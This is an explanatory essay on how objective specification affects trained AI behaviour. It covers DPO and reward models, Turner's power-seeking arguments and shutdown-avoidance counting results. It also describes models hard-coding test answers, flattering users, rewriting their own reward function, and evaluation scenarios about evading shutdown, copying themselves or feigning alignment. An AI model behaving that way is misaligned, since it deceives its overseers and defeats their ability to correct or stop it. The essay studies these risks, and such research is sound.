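Shi and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward can be less accurate than a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons. In their task, answers have two tokens, and d features describe the first token but only k of them affect its reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can be as low as the order of k·ln d/n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of the order of d/n once n is large. If d is 10,000 and k is 50, then k·ln d is about 460, roughly a twentieth of d. Achieving the reward model's lower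 error requires an estimator that may be impractical to compute, and an efficient one has a weaker guarantee, of the order of √(k·ln d/n).

Shi and colleagues also tested the theory on a 774-million-parameter model, using another model to supply the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, the two-stage method did better than an online version of DPO. When they restricted the reward model instead, online DPO did better. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. These experiments were small, but they cite larger studies by others with results in the same direction.

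Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of people's and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The implicit reward in these methods also has errors, and training can push the policy towards them.

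### Relabelled data

Does Turner's counting argument apply to agents like these? *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* treats retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. For a cloned agent, the parameter of the training process is a dataset of human behaviour. The argument below is an inference from the paper's definitions, not a published theorem.

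Suppose a company records whether its night staff hand over to the day shift when a supervisor tells them to, or carry on with one of ten other tasks. If an agent maximises utility and each of the eleven results has its own utility, at least ten times as many ways of reassigning those utilities among the results would lead it to carry on as would lead it to hand over.

Copying is retargetable in the same way if every conceivable dataset counts. If most people in the records hand over, and "hands over" is swapped with one of the ten tasks throughout, a policy trained on the altered records will usually carry on with that task. The ten possible swaps give ten different datasets, so the ratio is again at least ten to one. But the altered records describe a workforce that routinely ignores its supervisor, and few companies would collect such data. The set of plausible datasets contains the original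 but not the relabelled versions, so the closure condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. A policy trained on the original records will probably hand over, because most of the staff did.

Copies can still seek power. In nearly all recordings of people playing Pac-Man, the players run away from ghosts, so a copy will too. No plausible dataset favours death, so the closure condition holds trivially, but the theorem then adds nothing to what the recordings already show. In both examples, the tendency comes from the people in the data and has little to do with the number of available outcomes.

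Copying judgments differs from copying actions because people can disagree about final results while the same means serves most of them. All six rankings of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are plausible for some traveller. If all six are equally common, and the same three utilities are always assigned to first, second and third place, a planner that learns each traveller's ranking will choose the connecting airport for four travellers out of six, even if nobody told it that keeping options open is useful. A copy of the agency's staff buys the connecting ticket as often as they did, without making this calculation. If the staff always flew customers straight to Amsterdam, the copy will too.

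## One decision worked out under each method

Turner's two methods differ in the form of the function, the source of the information and the use of imitation. A small invented example makes it possible to change these one at a time. A machine either works or idles, and its operator is either present or absent. The machine's owner assigns these utilities:

| | Operator present | Operator absent |
|---|---|---|
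| Machine works | 3 | −10 |
| Machine idles | 0 | 1 |

The machine earns money if it works with the operator, but it may start a fire if it works alone. If it is going to idle anyway, the owner would rather the operator did something else.

Each version of the machine faces two tests. In the first, it knows whether the operator is there and decides whether to work. In the second, it is idle and alone, and it can either call the operator and start up at once or stay as it is, which is worth 1. If it calls, the operator arrives in time with probability p and the machine works under supervision. If the operator doesn't arrive in time, the machine works alone.

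### Complete preferences and an unrestricted utility function

One designer writes the four utilities into the machine. It works when the operator is present, since 3 is more than 0, and idles when the operator is absent, since 1 is more than −10. Calling has an expected utility of 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10, which is more than the 1 from idling when p is above 11/13, or about 0.846. The machine therefore calls if p is 0.9, which gives 1.7, and stays idle if p is 0.8, which gives 0.4.

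Another designer never sees these numbers and supplies the owner's preferences over lotteries. The owner is indifferent between idling alone and a lottery with an 11/13 chance of the best state and a 2/13 chance of the worst. She is also indifferent between idling with the operator and a lottery with a 10/13 chance of the best state and a 3/13 chance of the worst. If her preferences are coherent, these two facts determine the rest of them, and the four states have utilities of 1, 11/13, 10/13 and 0, from best to worst. Multiplying these by 13 and subtracting 10 gives the first designer's numbers, so the two machines make the same choices between gambles.

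### A weighted sum of two features

Now suppose the designer knows everything about the owner's preferences but must write a linear function. Let m be 1 if the machine works and 0 if it idles, and let o be 1 if the operator is present and 0 if not. The function is

u = c + a·m + b·o

With the operator present, working must score higher than idling, so c + a + b > c + b, which means a is positive. With the operator absent, idling must score higher, so c > c + a, which means a is negative. Since a can't be both, no linear function of these features reproduces even the owner's ranking. The same proof works for any two yes-or-no features if the better setting of one depends on the setting of the other.

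Features can also interact without reversing a preference. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give someone a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. This person always prefers health to illness, and weights of 2 for health and 1 for wealth reproduce the ranking of the four states. But the weights don't reproduce the person's choices between gambles. A gamble in which all four states are equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while a coin toss between having both and having neither has an expected utility of 2.5. Every weighted sum rates the two gambles equally, because both give an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth.

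According to Bacchus and Grove, a utility function can be written as a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same probabilities. The machine's owner is far from indifferent. She values a coin toss between her two best states at 2 and one between her two worst at −5, though in both the machine has a 50% chance of working and the operator has a 50% chance of being present.

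A designer could still look for the weights that come closest. The least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared errors over the four states, has weights of −4 for working and 6 for the operator's presence, and a constant of −2.5. Another designer might skip the fitting, reason that work and supervision are both good, and give each a weight of 1.

| State | Owner's utility | Least-squares fit | Both weights +1 |
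|---|---|---|---|
| Works with operator | 3 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Idles alone | 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Idles with operator | 0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Works alone | −10 | −6.5 | 1 |

The fitted function is wrong by 3.5 in every state. The −10 for working alone makes the weight on working negative, so the machine never works. The function gives its highest value to idling with the operator, so if the machine were certain of an answer, it would call the operator and then stand idle.

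The hand-set weights correctly identify the best state. But they add a point for working whether or not anyone is there, so the machine starts up when it is alone, which is the worst state. Neither machine would benefit from a sensor that detects the operator, because working changes the score by the same amount whether or not the operator is there.

In the gamble, a machine with a linear function calls the operator if a + b·p is positive. The least-squares machine therefore calls when p is above 2/3. The machine with weights of +1 calls at any p, even zero.

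The designer can repair the function by adding a feature that equals 1 only when the machine works with the operator present. A constant of 1 and weights of −11, −1 and 14 then reproduce the owner's utilities exactly. This takes four numbers for four states, as many as listing the utilities directly. With twenty yes-or-no features, a weight for every feature and every pair would take 210 weights, far fewer than the roughly one million possible states. This function would fail again if three features interacted.

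### The ranking alone

The next case drops the restriction on form and gives the designer less information. The owner compares every pair of states once, without mistakes, so the designer learns only the ranking. The designer then assigns equally spaced utilities of 3 for working with the operator, 2 for idling alone, 1 for idling with the operator and 0 for working alone.

This machine works when the operator is present and idles when alone, as the owner wants. But it calls the operator whenever 3p is more than 2, so its threshold for p is 2/3 instead of 11/13. If p is 0.7, it calls, which is worth −0.9 by the owner's utilities, while doing nothing is worth 1.

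The answers don't support equal spacing over other spacings that fit them. Utilities of 3, 2.9, 1 and 0 also fit and give a threshold of about 0.97, while 3, 1.1, 1 and 0 give about 0.37. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) warns that if a designer picks one function from all those that fit, some of the preferences inferred from it may come only from that arbitrary pick. It proposes inferring only the preferences that hold under every fitting function. For the machine, that would settle both decisions in which it knows where the operator is, but leave the gamble open at every p between 0 and 1.

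Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result for language models. No training algorithm given only which of two answers people prefer can always select the most preferred of the available models. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another does slightly better on two other prompts, each worth 0.2. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. The same problem arises here without a gamble, because the algorithm has to weigh one difference against others with no information about their sizes.

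### Why choice frequencies hardly help

The designer could ask the owner the same questions many times and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn her choice frequencies into gaps between scores. Suppose her answers follow the formula exactly, with her utilities as the scores. She then prefers idling alone to working with the operator about 12% of the time, because the gap is 2, and she reverses her ranking of the two idling states about 27% of the time, because the gap is 1. A few hundred answers are enough to estimate both gaps fairly well.

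The threshold also depends on how bad it is to work alone. That state is 10 below the next worst, so the owner picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 1/22,000

A thousand answers to this question will probably contain no reversals. At 95% confidence, that result rules out a gap below about 5.8 but sets no upper limit on it. Even if the other two gaps are known, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.77 to just under 1.

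Even perfectly measured frequencies are useful only if the formula is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, stress that inferring the sizes of rewards from noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on unlimited data. Suppose the designer assumes the owner's errors follow a normal curve instead of the Bradley–Terry one. The same three frequencies for neighbouring states in the ranking then imply gaps in the ratio 1.18 to 0.62 to 3.91, and the threshold falls from 0.846 to about 0.79.

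People also make careless mistakes. If the owner presses the wrong button one time in a hundred on the question about working alone, the formula gives a gap of about 4.6 instead of 10. With the other gaps unchanged, the threshold drops to 0.74.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people keep making errors even when the difference is extreme. This keeps an accidental answer from distorting the fit, but it also makes large gaps hard to tell apart. The model now predicts reversals 5.004% of the time for a gap of 10 and 5.000% for a gap of 20. No realistic amount of data could separate these gaps, yet the machine's threshold is 0.846 for a gap of 10 and 0.913 for a gap of 20. Knox and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the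 choice of 10%. In their own tests of such a model, they estimated the share of random answers from the data.

Small errors in near-certain frequencies can also cause errors in other predictions. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine data in which people choose option i over k 99% of the time and k over j 2% of the time. Two trained models both learn the 2% correctly, but instead of 99%, one learns 99.99% and the other 98.01%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model that learned 99.99% predicts that people choose i over j about 99.5% of the time, although the paper prints 96%. The other model predicts that they do so half the time.

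Real datasets rarely include frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum note that these datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two answers. A reward model can still pool information across similar cases, but the size of the gap then depends on which cases it treats as similar.

### Asking about sizes directly

The standard gamble takes far fewer answers. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) uses questions of this kind and tracks which utility functions remain consistent with the answers. Suppose the designer asks the owner to choose between idling alone and the gamble, starting at p = 0.5 and always asking next about the middle of the remaining range. She refuses the gamble at 0.5 and 0.75, accepts it at 0.875, refuses it at 0.8125 and 0.84375, and accepts it at about 0.859 and 0.852. After seven answers, the designer knows that her threshold lies between about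 0.844 and 0.852.

The designer learns more about the threshold from these seven answers than from thousands of comparisons between sure outcomes, but only if the owner answers questions about gambles coherently. A careless early answer would permanently confine the search to the wrong half of the range, so a real designer would repeat some questions.

Whitfill and Slocum asked instead how much people would pay to replace one answer with a better one. Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and they reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. On pairs kept out of training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained only on the choices. The test favours the first model, because only that model had been trained on amounts. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes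 that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

### Copying the owner's actions

Finally, suppose the owner runs the machine herself for a while, without being asked anything, and a designer trains a copy of her behavior on the records. (A copy of her judgments would be one of the fitted machines above.) She works when the operator is present and idles when the operator is absent. When she is alone with the machine, the operator's chance of arriving is always either 0.9 or 0.8, and she calls only when it is 0.9.

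The copy does the same in all four situations. At 0.85 it has no recorded case to copy. If it follows the nearest one, it switches at 0.85, which is very close to the owner's threshold of 0.846, but only by luck. If her recorded refusal had been at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the copy would switch at 0.75, where calling is worth −0.25.

The gap in the records remains if a designer reads the same actions as preferences rather than as behavior to imitate. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) explains that each preference between two lotteries gives a linear inequality that the unknown utilities must satisfy. If the best state is worth 3 and the worst −10, calling at 0.9 implies that idling alone is worth at most 1.7, and refusing at 0.8 implies that it is worth at least 0.4. These bounds still allow any threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

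But a machine that maximises utility must have a single threshold, whereas a copy could call at 0.83 and refuse at 0.87 without contradicting its records. The maximiser's choices in one gamble also constrain its choices in others. Suppose the machine now waits for the operator before starting. If the operator arrives too late for any work, the machine will have sat idle wih the operator present instead of working alone. The owner ranks that above working alone, so a coherent agent that accepted the old gamble at 0.9 must accept this one too, but nothing in the copy's training requires the copy to do so.

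Like the copy that kept paying for refundable tickets, this copy doesn't adjust when the stakes change. If a guard raised the utility of working alone from −10 to 0, a planner's threshold would fall to 1/3, but the copy would still refuse at 0.8.

### The machines compared

| Machine | Operator present | Operator absent | Calls the operator when p is above | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
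| Complete coherent preferences | works | idles | 0.846 | none |
| Unrestricted utility function | works | idles | 0.846 | none |
| Linear, least-squares fit | idles | idles | 0.667 | form |
| Linear, both weights +1 | works | works | any value | form, and the designer's choice of weights |
| Ranking, equally spaced | works | idles | 0.667 | information |
| 1,000 answers about the worst state, no reversals | works | idles | somewhere from 0.77 to 1 | information |
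| Copy of the owner's actions | works | idles | unsettled from 0.8 to 0.9 | information for the gap, imitation for how the copy fills it |

The least-squares machine and the equally spaced machine happen to have the same threshold, so a designer who tested them only on the gamble could not tell them apart. Answers to seven questions about gambles would correct the equally spaced machine, but no number of answers would correct the least-squares machine until the designer gave it a feature for working under supervision.

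## What language models trained in these ways do

Developers train language models with methods that resemble the ones compared so far. A programmed score, such as the result of running automatic tests on code the model writes, corresponds to a written utility function. A preference model fitted to people's choices between answers corresponds to elicited preferences. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, is behavioural cloning applied to text.

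The parallels are loose, partly because programmed scores are seldom linear in features. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. If code earns a point only by passing all ten tests, passing one test adds nothing unless the other nine also pass, which a weighted sum of the ten results can't represent. The weighted checklists used in rubric-based training are much closer to Turner's example. People who supply preferences usually compare pieces of text, so they judge how an answer reads and may never learn what happens when someone acts on it. The responses that a model copies in fine-tuning may come from another language model instead of a person.

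Developers also combine these methods. Before they apply any of them, a language model has learned to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. So even a model that then trains only on programmed scores starts out as a kind of imitator of that text.

### Training signals and learned goals

In his 2021 comparison, Turner assumes that an agent pursues whatever objective its designer specifies. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that trained agents often won't. He describes reward as a tool for shaping an agent's habits, and says the agent may or may not come to want reward as a result.

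Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and the movements of its arm, and training strengthens the computations that led to the successful action. If the robot later works out that the button causes its training, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. Pressing the button would train it to press again, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Turner therefore expects a robot that cares about clearing rubbish not to press the button.

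The simplest algorithm of the kind he discusses, called REINFORCE, shows what reward does mechanically. After the model gives response y to prompt x and gets reward R, the algorithm makes this change:

change in parameters = α · R · ∇ ln π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response, ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes it more probable, and α is a fixed step size. Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss makes the same change with R equal to 1, except that y comes from a recording instead of the model. A reward of 2 doubles the step, and a negative reward reverses it. This is why Turner compares reward to a separate learning rate for each piece of data. The rule does not require the trained model to represent R or to pursue it.

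Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, it will do equally well whether it wants reward, the goal or red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at fitness.

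Turner limited the argument to algorithms that train a policy directly, without using a model of the environment to plan. It doesn't apply to a planner that searches for whatever its preference model scores highly, because that planner is built to pursue the specified score. People dispute how much of modern reinforcement learning the argument covers. According to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has conceded that he overlooked pretraining. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it.

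Turner wrote that his own paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal. He thought his later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, makes this mistake less strongly, partly because it discusses utility functions and learned policies. He still considers the later results informative about decision-makers that care about something, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. Those results are based on counting what agents with various goals would do, and they don't show which goals training produces.

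This gap can arise with any of the methods. A preference model's scores are usually used as reward when training a language model, and Turner makes a similar point about the loss signals used in supervised learning. Two specifications that imply different incentives could therefore produce models with similar goals, and a single specification could produce models with different goals.

### Goals that fit the training equally well

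Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that an agent may seek power even if it does not learn the reward it trained on. They start from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent trains on levels where the coin is always at the far end. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

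Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. For any training-compatible goal that favours shutting down, we can swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of another new state to which the agent can keep returning. The altered goal still fits the training, because the swap changes no reward the agent ever received. Shutting down was best under the original goal, so the shutdown state had the higher reward of the two. After the swap, the agent can collect that higher reward repeatedly by carrying on.

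If n states allow such a swap, each goal that leads the agent to choose shutdown has n distinct counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. The retargetability theorem then implies that, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

The number of states that qualify depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards, since the repeated visits must together be worth more than the single reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent can first reach a state five steps after it would have shut down and can return every ten steps. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, all the visits together are worth 0.59/(1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.91 of one immediate visit, and the swap may fail. At 5%, they are worth about 1.93 immediate visits, and the swap works.

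Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with training, each equally likely. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent discounts the future only slightly. Finally, they assume that the new situation is so different that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

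The result depends mostly on the random choice, which treats the reward of each unseen state as independent of everything the agent learned. The two goals in CoinRun, however, are simple rules that apply to both old and new levels. If trained agents tend to learn such rules, most swaps produce goals that no agent would learn, just as most relabellings of a linear utility function are not linear. The proportion could then be far above or below n/(n + 1).

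The set of goals compatible with training depends only on what the agent did in training. If a programmed score and a preference model lead to the same behaviour in the same training situations, this set is the same for both. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, the agent is then equally likely to avoid shutdown with either method. The choice of method could still matter in practice, by changing how the agent behaves in training or which compatible goals it is likely to learn.

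### Gaming tests and flattering people

Language models trained on programmed scores find ways to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a function may hard-code the answers the tests expect. In a follow-up essay, Turner calls this *specification gaming* and distinguishes it from *reward optimisation*, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. He recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, cut corners more than any other released model he had used.

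The best-known test of reward optimisation is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Turner reports that the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, and he counts this as support for his essay. The support is limited because a model might leave its reward function alone for several reasons, including earlier training against tampering. Turner notes that the experiment covers only tampering, and that nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model chose an ordinary action to get reward.

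A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may mean only that it is trying to do well, or it may be repeating what it has read about AI. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or as an end in itself.

Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, because models are pretrained on text that describes clever AIs as pursuing reward, and may come to behave that way. He also thinks developers could easily train a model to prioritise reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser unprompted. For a model to count as evidence against this prediction, it would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and also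 try to influence the reward signal itself.

In preference training, the score depends on what a person likes to read, so a model can raise it by flattering the reader or agreeing with a mistaken opinion. This resembles the robot hand that won approval by hovering in front of a ball. In both cases the person's judgment is wrong, and training can push the model towards what the person wrongly approves of. Training a model to copy responses doesn't push it towards flattery in this way, but the model will flatter people about as often as the responses it copies do.

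Rates of cheating on coding tests and of flattery in conversation are hard to compare, because a conversation has no tests to cheat on. Finding more cheating in one model and more flattery in another may only show which tasks each model was trained on. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the task, a developer would have to score the same coding answers with tests to train one model and with people's comparisons to train another, then look for both failures in each model.

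### One model after each stage of training

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, to find out whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. The scenarios test whether a model will evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive people or pretend to be aligned. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models may also differ in size, architecture and data.

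*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reduced this problem by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers had released versions after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and at many points during RLVR. Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers.

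| Version | Nearest counterpart | Positive answers out of 76 | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | copied responses | 19 (25.0%) | 75.0% |
| After direct preference optimisation | preferences | 29 (38.2%) | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | programmed score | 35 (46.1%) | 55.3% |
| RLVR, final | programmed score | 9 (11.8%) | 88.2% |

The RLVR versions, all trained on the same programmed score, had both the highest and the lowest rates of instrumental behaviour, depending on how long training lasted. Comparing the preference-trained version with only one of them could therefore have led to either conclusion about which method makes such behaviour more common.

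The fall from the first version to the last is fairly well supported. Thirteen scenarios changed from positive to negative, and three changed the other way. The paper's abstract and main text report different p-values for the fall in scores, but all are between 0.009 and 0.03. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The rise after preference training is less certain. Eighteen scenarios became positive and eight became negative, and a sign test on those 26 changes gives a p-value of about 0.08. The two judges also agreed least at the step 200 peak, on little more than half of the answers. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation may increase such behaviour more persistently than reinforcement learning, but they had only one version from that stage, so they couldn't see the effect of further preference optimisation.

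Even within one model, the training stages differ in more than method. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, uses different data and lasts for a different time. The final version has had all three kinds of training, so its low rate might depend on the earlier stages. The experimenters also capped response length at 1,024. If later versions reason longer before answering, the cap could cut off more of their answers and so lower the rate.

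The scenarios also require only text responses, and some encourage the behaviour they measure. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics may disrupt, and it is asked to describe any steps people might not immediately notice. If it describes such steps, that is weak evidence about what it would do with real tools. Alparslan and colleagues found that the tone of the prompts explained about 15% of the variation in scores and did not account for the final fall.

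They suggest that fall may have occurred because whether a mathematical answer is correct has little to do with acquiring resources or staying in operation, so a narrow score gives a model little direct reason to do either. On this view, what the score covers matters more than whether somebody programmed it. A preference model trained only on comparisons of mathematical answers might have the same effect.

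### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Instead of looking for particular behaviour, researchers can treat a language model as the traveller in the standard example and ask it what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve:

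P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance across answers, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should do so 69% of the time.

More capable models fitted the formula better. Preference cycles among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. The utilities models gave to lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which still leaves many decisions that the fitted utilities don't explain.

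The models also showed signs of instrumental values. In 20 small scenarios, each starting state led to a good or bad ending with stated probabilities. For example, one start might have a 70% chance of the good ending and another a 20% chance. Larger models came closer to valuing each starting state by where it was likely to lead, as a planner would. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. Larger models also gave lower utility to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but they did the same for futures in which their own strongest preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

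Among models of similar capability, the more capable ones had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If they are right, pretraining data may shape these preferences more than how developers later specify an objective.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar doubted that the preferences were so coherent in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this standard, and the best configuration reached 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome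 directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

A model has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, but prefers B to the improved A. The two studies can both be right about how common such cycles are. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot, so a model's preferences among them rarely form a cycle. Cycles are more likely among neighbouring versions, which differ only slightly, as Tversky's neighbouring gambles did.

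The test is strict because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. The best-fitting steadily rising curve still explained about 93% of the variation in how often models chose each version. Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear benefit from size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so how a model uses its preferences when it chooses can matter more than its size.

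One base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for a further-trained version without reasoning. Part of this gap may come from the measurement rather than the later training, because the researchers measured the base model through its word probabilities and the others through their answers. Word probabilities can dip slightly where a count of 20 answers would stay the same.

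### Copying a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model on preferences in almost exactly the way Turner described. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from United States census data, and recorded how its members split between the two outcomes in each pair. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the same distribution of answers. This is behavioural cloning on preferences over states of the world, elicited from simulated people instead of real ones.

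The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on preferences kept out of training. It named its own highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%. The training changed what the model said it preferred, and may have slightly weakened the link between those preferences and its answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on a linear utility function fitted to the same assembly, so their result covers only one side of Turner's comparison.

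### What a direct comparison would hold fixed

None of these experiments changes only the method of specification. One that did would train copies of one pretrained model on the same prompts and the same set of judgments. Those judgments would come from a single source of preferences, such as a large reward model standing in for people, as in Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation.

One copy would train on a weighted sum of features, with weights fitted to those judgments. A second would train on a flexible preference model fitted to the same judgments, and comparing the two would show the effect of the function's form. A third would learn through supervised fine-tuning to give the answers the source prefers. Comparing it with the second would show the effect of imitation. A fourth would test the effect of the source by training on a weighted sum whose weights a designer chose without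 seeing the judgments.

The experimenters would also have to match the amount of optimisation. They could compare copies that had moved equally far from the original model, but the same distance can have different effects under imitation and reinforcement learning, so they would need to compare the copies at several distances. A single stopping point could be misleading, as OLMo-3's rise and fall during RLVR shows. They would also need several training runs for each copy to measure how much models trained by the same method differ by chance.

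All the copies would then do the same new tasks, using real tools in a closed environment. Staying in operation or gaining resources would help in some tasks but not in others. A useful check would be to give two more copies the same complete utility function over a small set of outcomes, one as numbers and the other as comparisons between lotteries. These specifications are equivalent by the theorem, so any consistent difference between the two copies would come from the training.
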